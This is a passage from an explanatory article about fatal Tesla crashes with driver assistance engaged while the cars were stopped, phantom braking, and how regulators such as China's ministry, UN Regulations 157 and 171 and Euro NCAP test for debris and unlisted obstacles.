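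The connection to driver assistance became public in August 2026, when Lambert matched both crashes to Tesla's redacted filings. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the filing for the Arizona crash lists clear weather and no unusual road conditions. Both filings list the car's speed as 0 mph and driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted the narrative and software version in both, as *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) also reports.

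The software may have braked for a false obstacle, or it may have stopped the car because the driver had stopped responding to warnings, as driver-assistance systems can do. The car may also have had a fault, or the driver may have stopped it. The reporting rules cover any use of the system in the 30 seconds before a crash, so "engaged" does not by itself prove that the software stopped the car.

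Unnecessary braking can also happen without an obstacle. On the Edmunds trip, the Model Y was on Autopilot when it slowed by about 20 mph at every intersection on one straight stretch of highway and displayed a message that it had detected curves.

Tesla told NHTSA that it holds data from both crashed cars. If those data showed that the cars had detected obstacles that weren't there, any assessment of occupancy networks would need to count the deaths, because a network that finds more debris but sometimes stops a car in a freeway lane may not make driving safer.

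### Debris in official tests

Regulators could require carmakers to show that their systems detect unlisted objects. Shao Mingfeng of Voyah, a Chinese carmaker that didn't take part in the Dongchedi tests, said the tests had exposed an industry-wide difficulty with "non-standard obstacles" and called for mandatory national standards. In April 2025, after the Xiaomi crash, China's industry ministry had already told carmakers to strengthen their testing. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for driver assistance.

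UN Regulation 157 applies to Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which drive without constant supervision in limited conditions. Its track tests include a stationary car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian, a target that represents a blocked lane and a target that is only partly in the lane. The last two come closest to a general obstacle, but the regulation doesn't specify an overturned vehicle or small debris.

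According to Popa, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, then sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outsiders can't check whether the authority tested the system with debris, or what it concluded.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, grades driver-assistance systems separately. In June 2025, Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* graded the Tesla Model S "Moderate" and the Kia EV3 "Very Good". The grade reflects how well a system keeps the driver engaged and its safety backup, so it does not measure obstacle detection. Euro NCAP's collision-avoidance tests have long used soft targets shaped like cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which are all standard detector classes. Euro NCAP revised its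 assessment for 2026.

Adding an overturned truck to such tests would help cars detect overturned trucks, but if the test always used the same dummy, carmakers could add pictures of it to their training data and make it one more listed class. To test for unlisted objects, a regulator would have to keep the objects secret, much as Nekrasov and colleagues withheld 51 of their 70 recordings, and change them regularly. The test would also have to include harmless objects such as plastic bags, so that a car could not pass by braking for everything.
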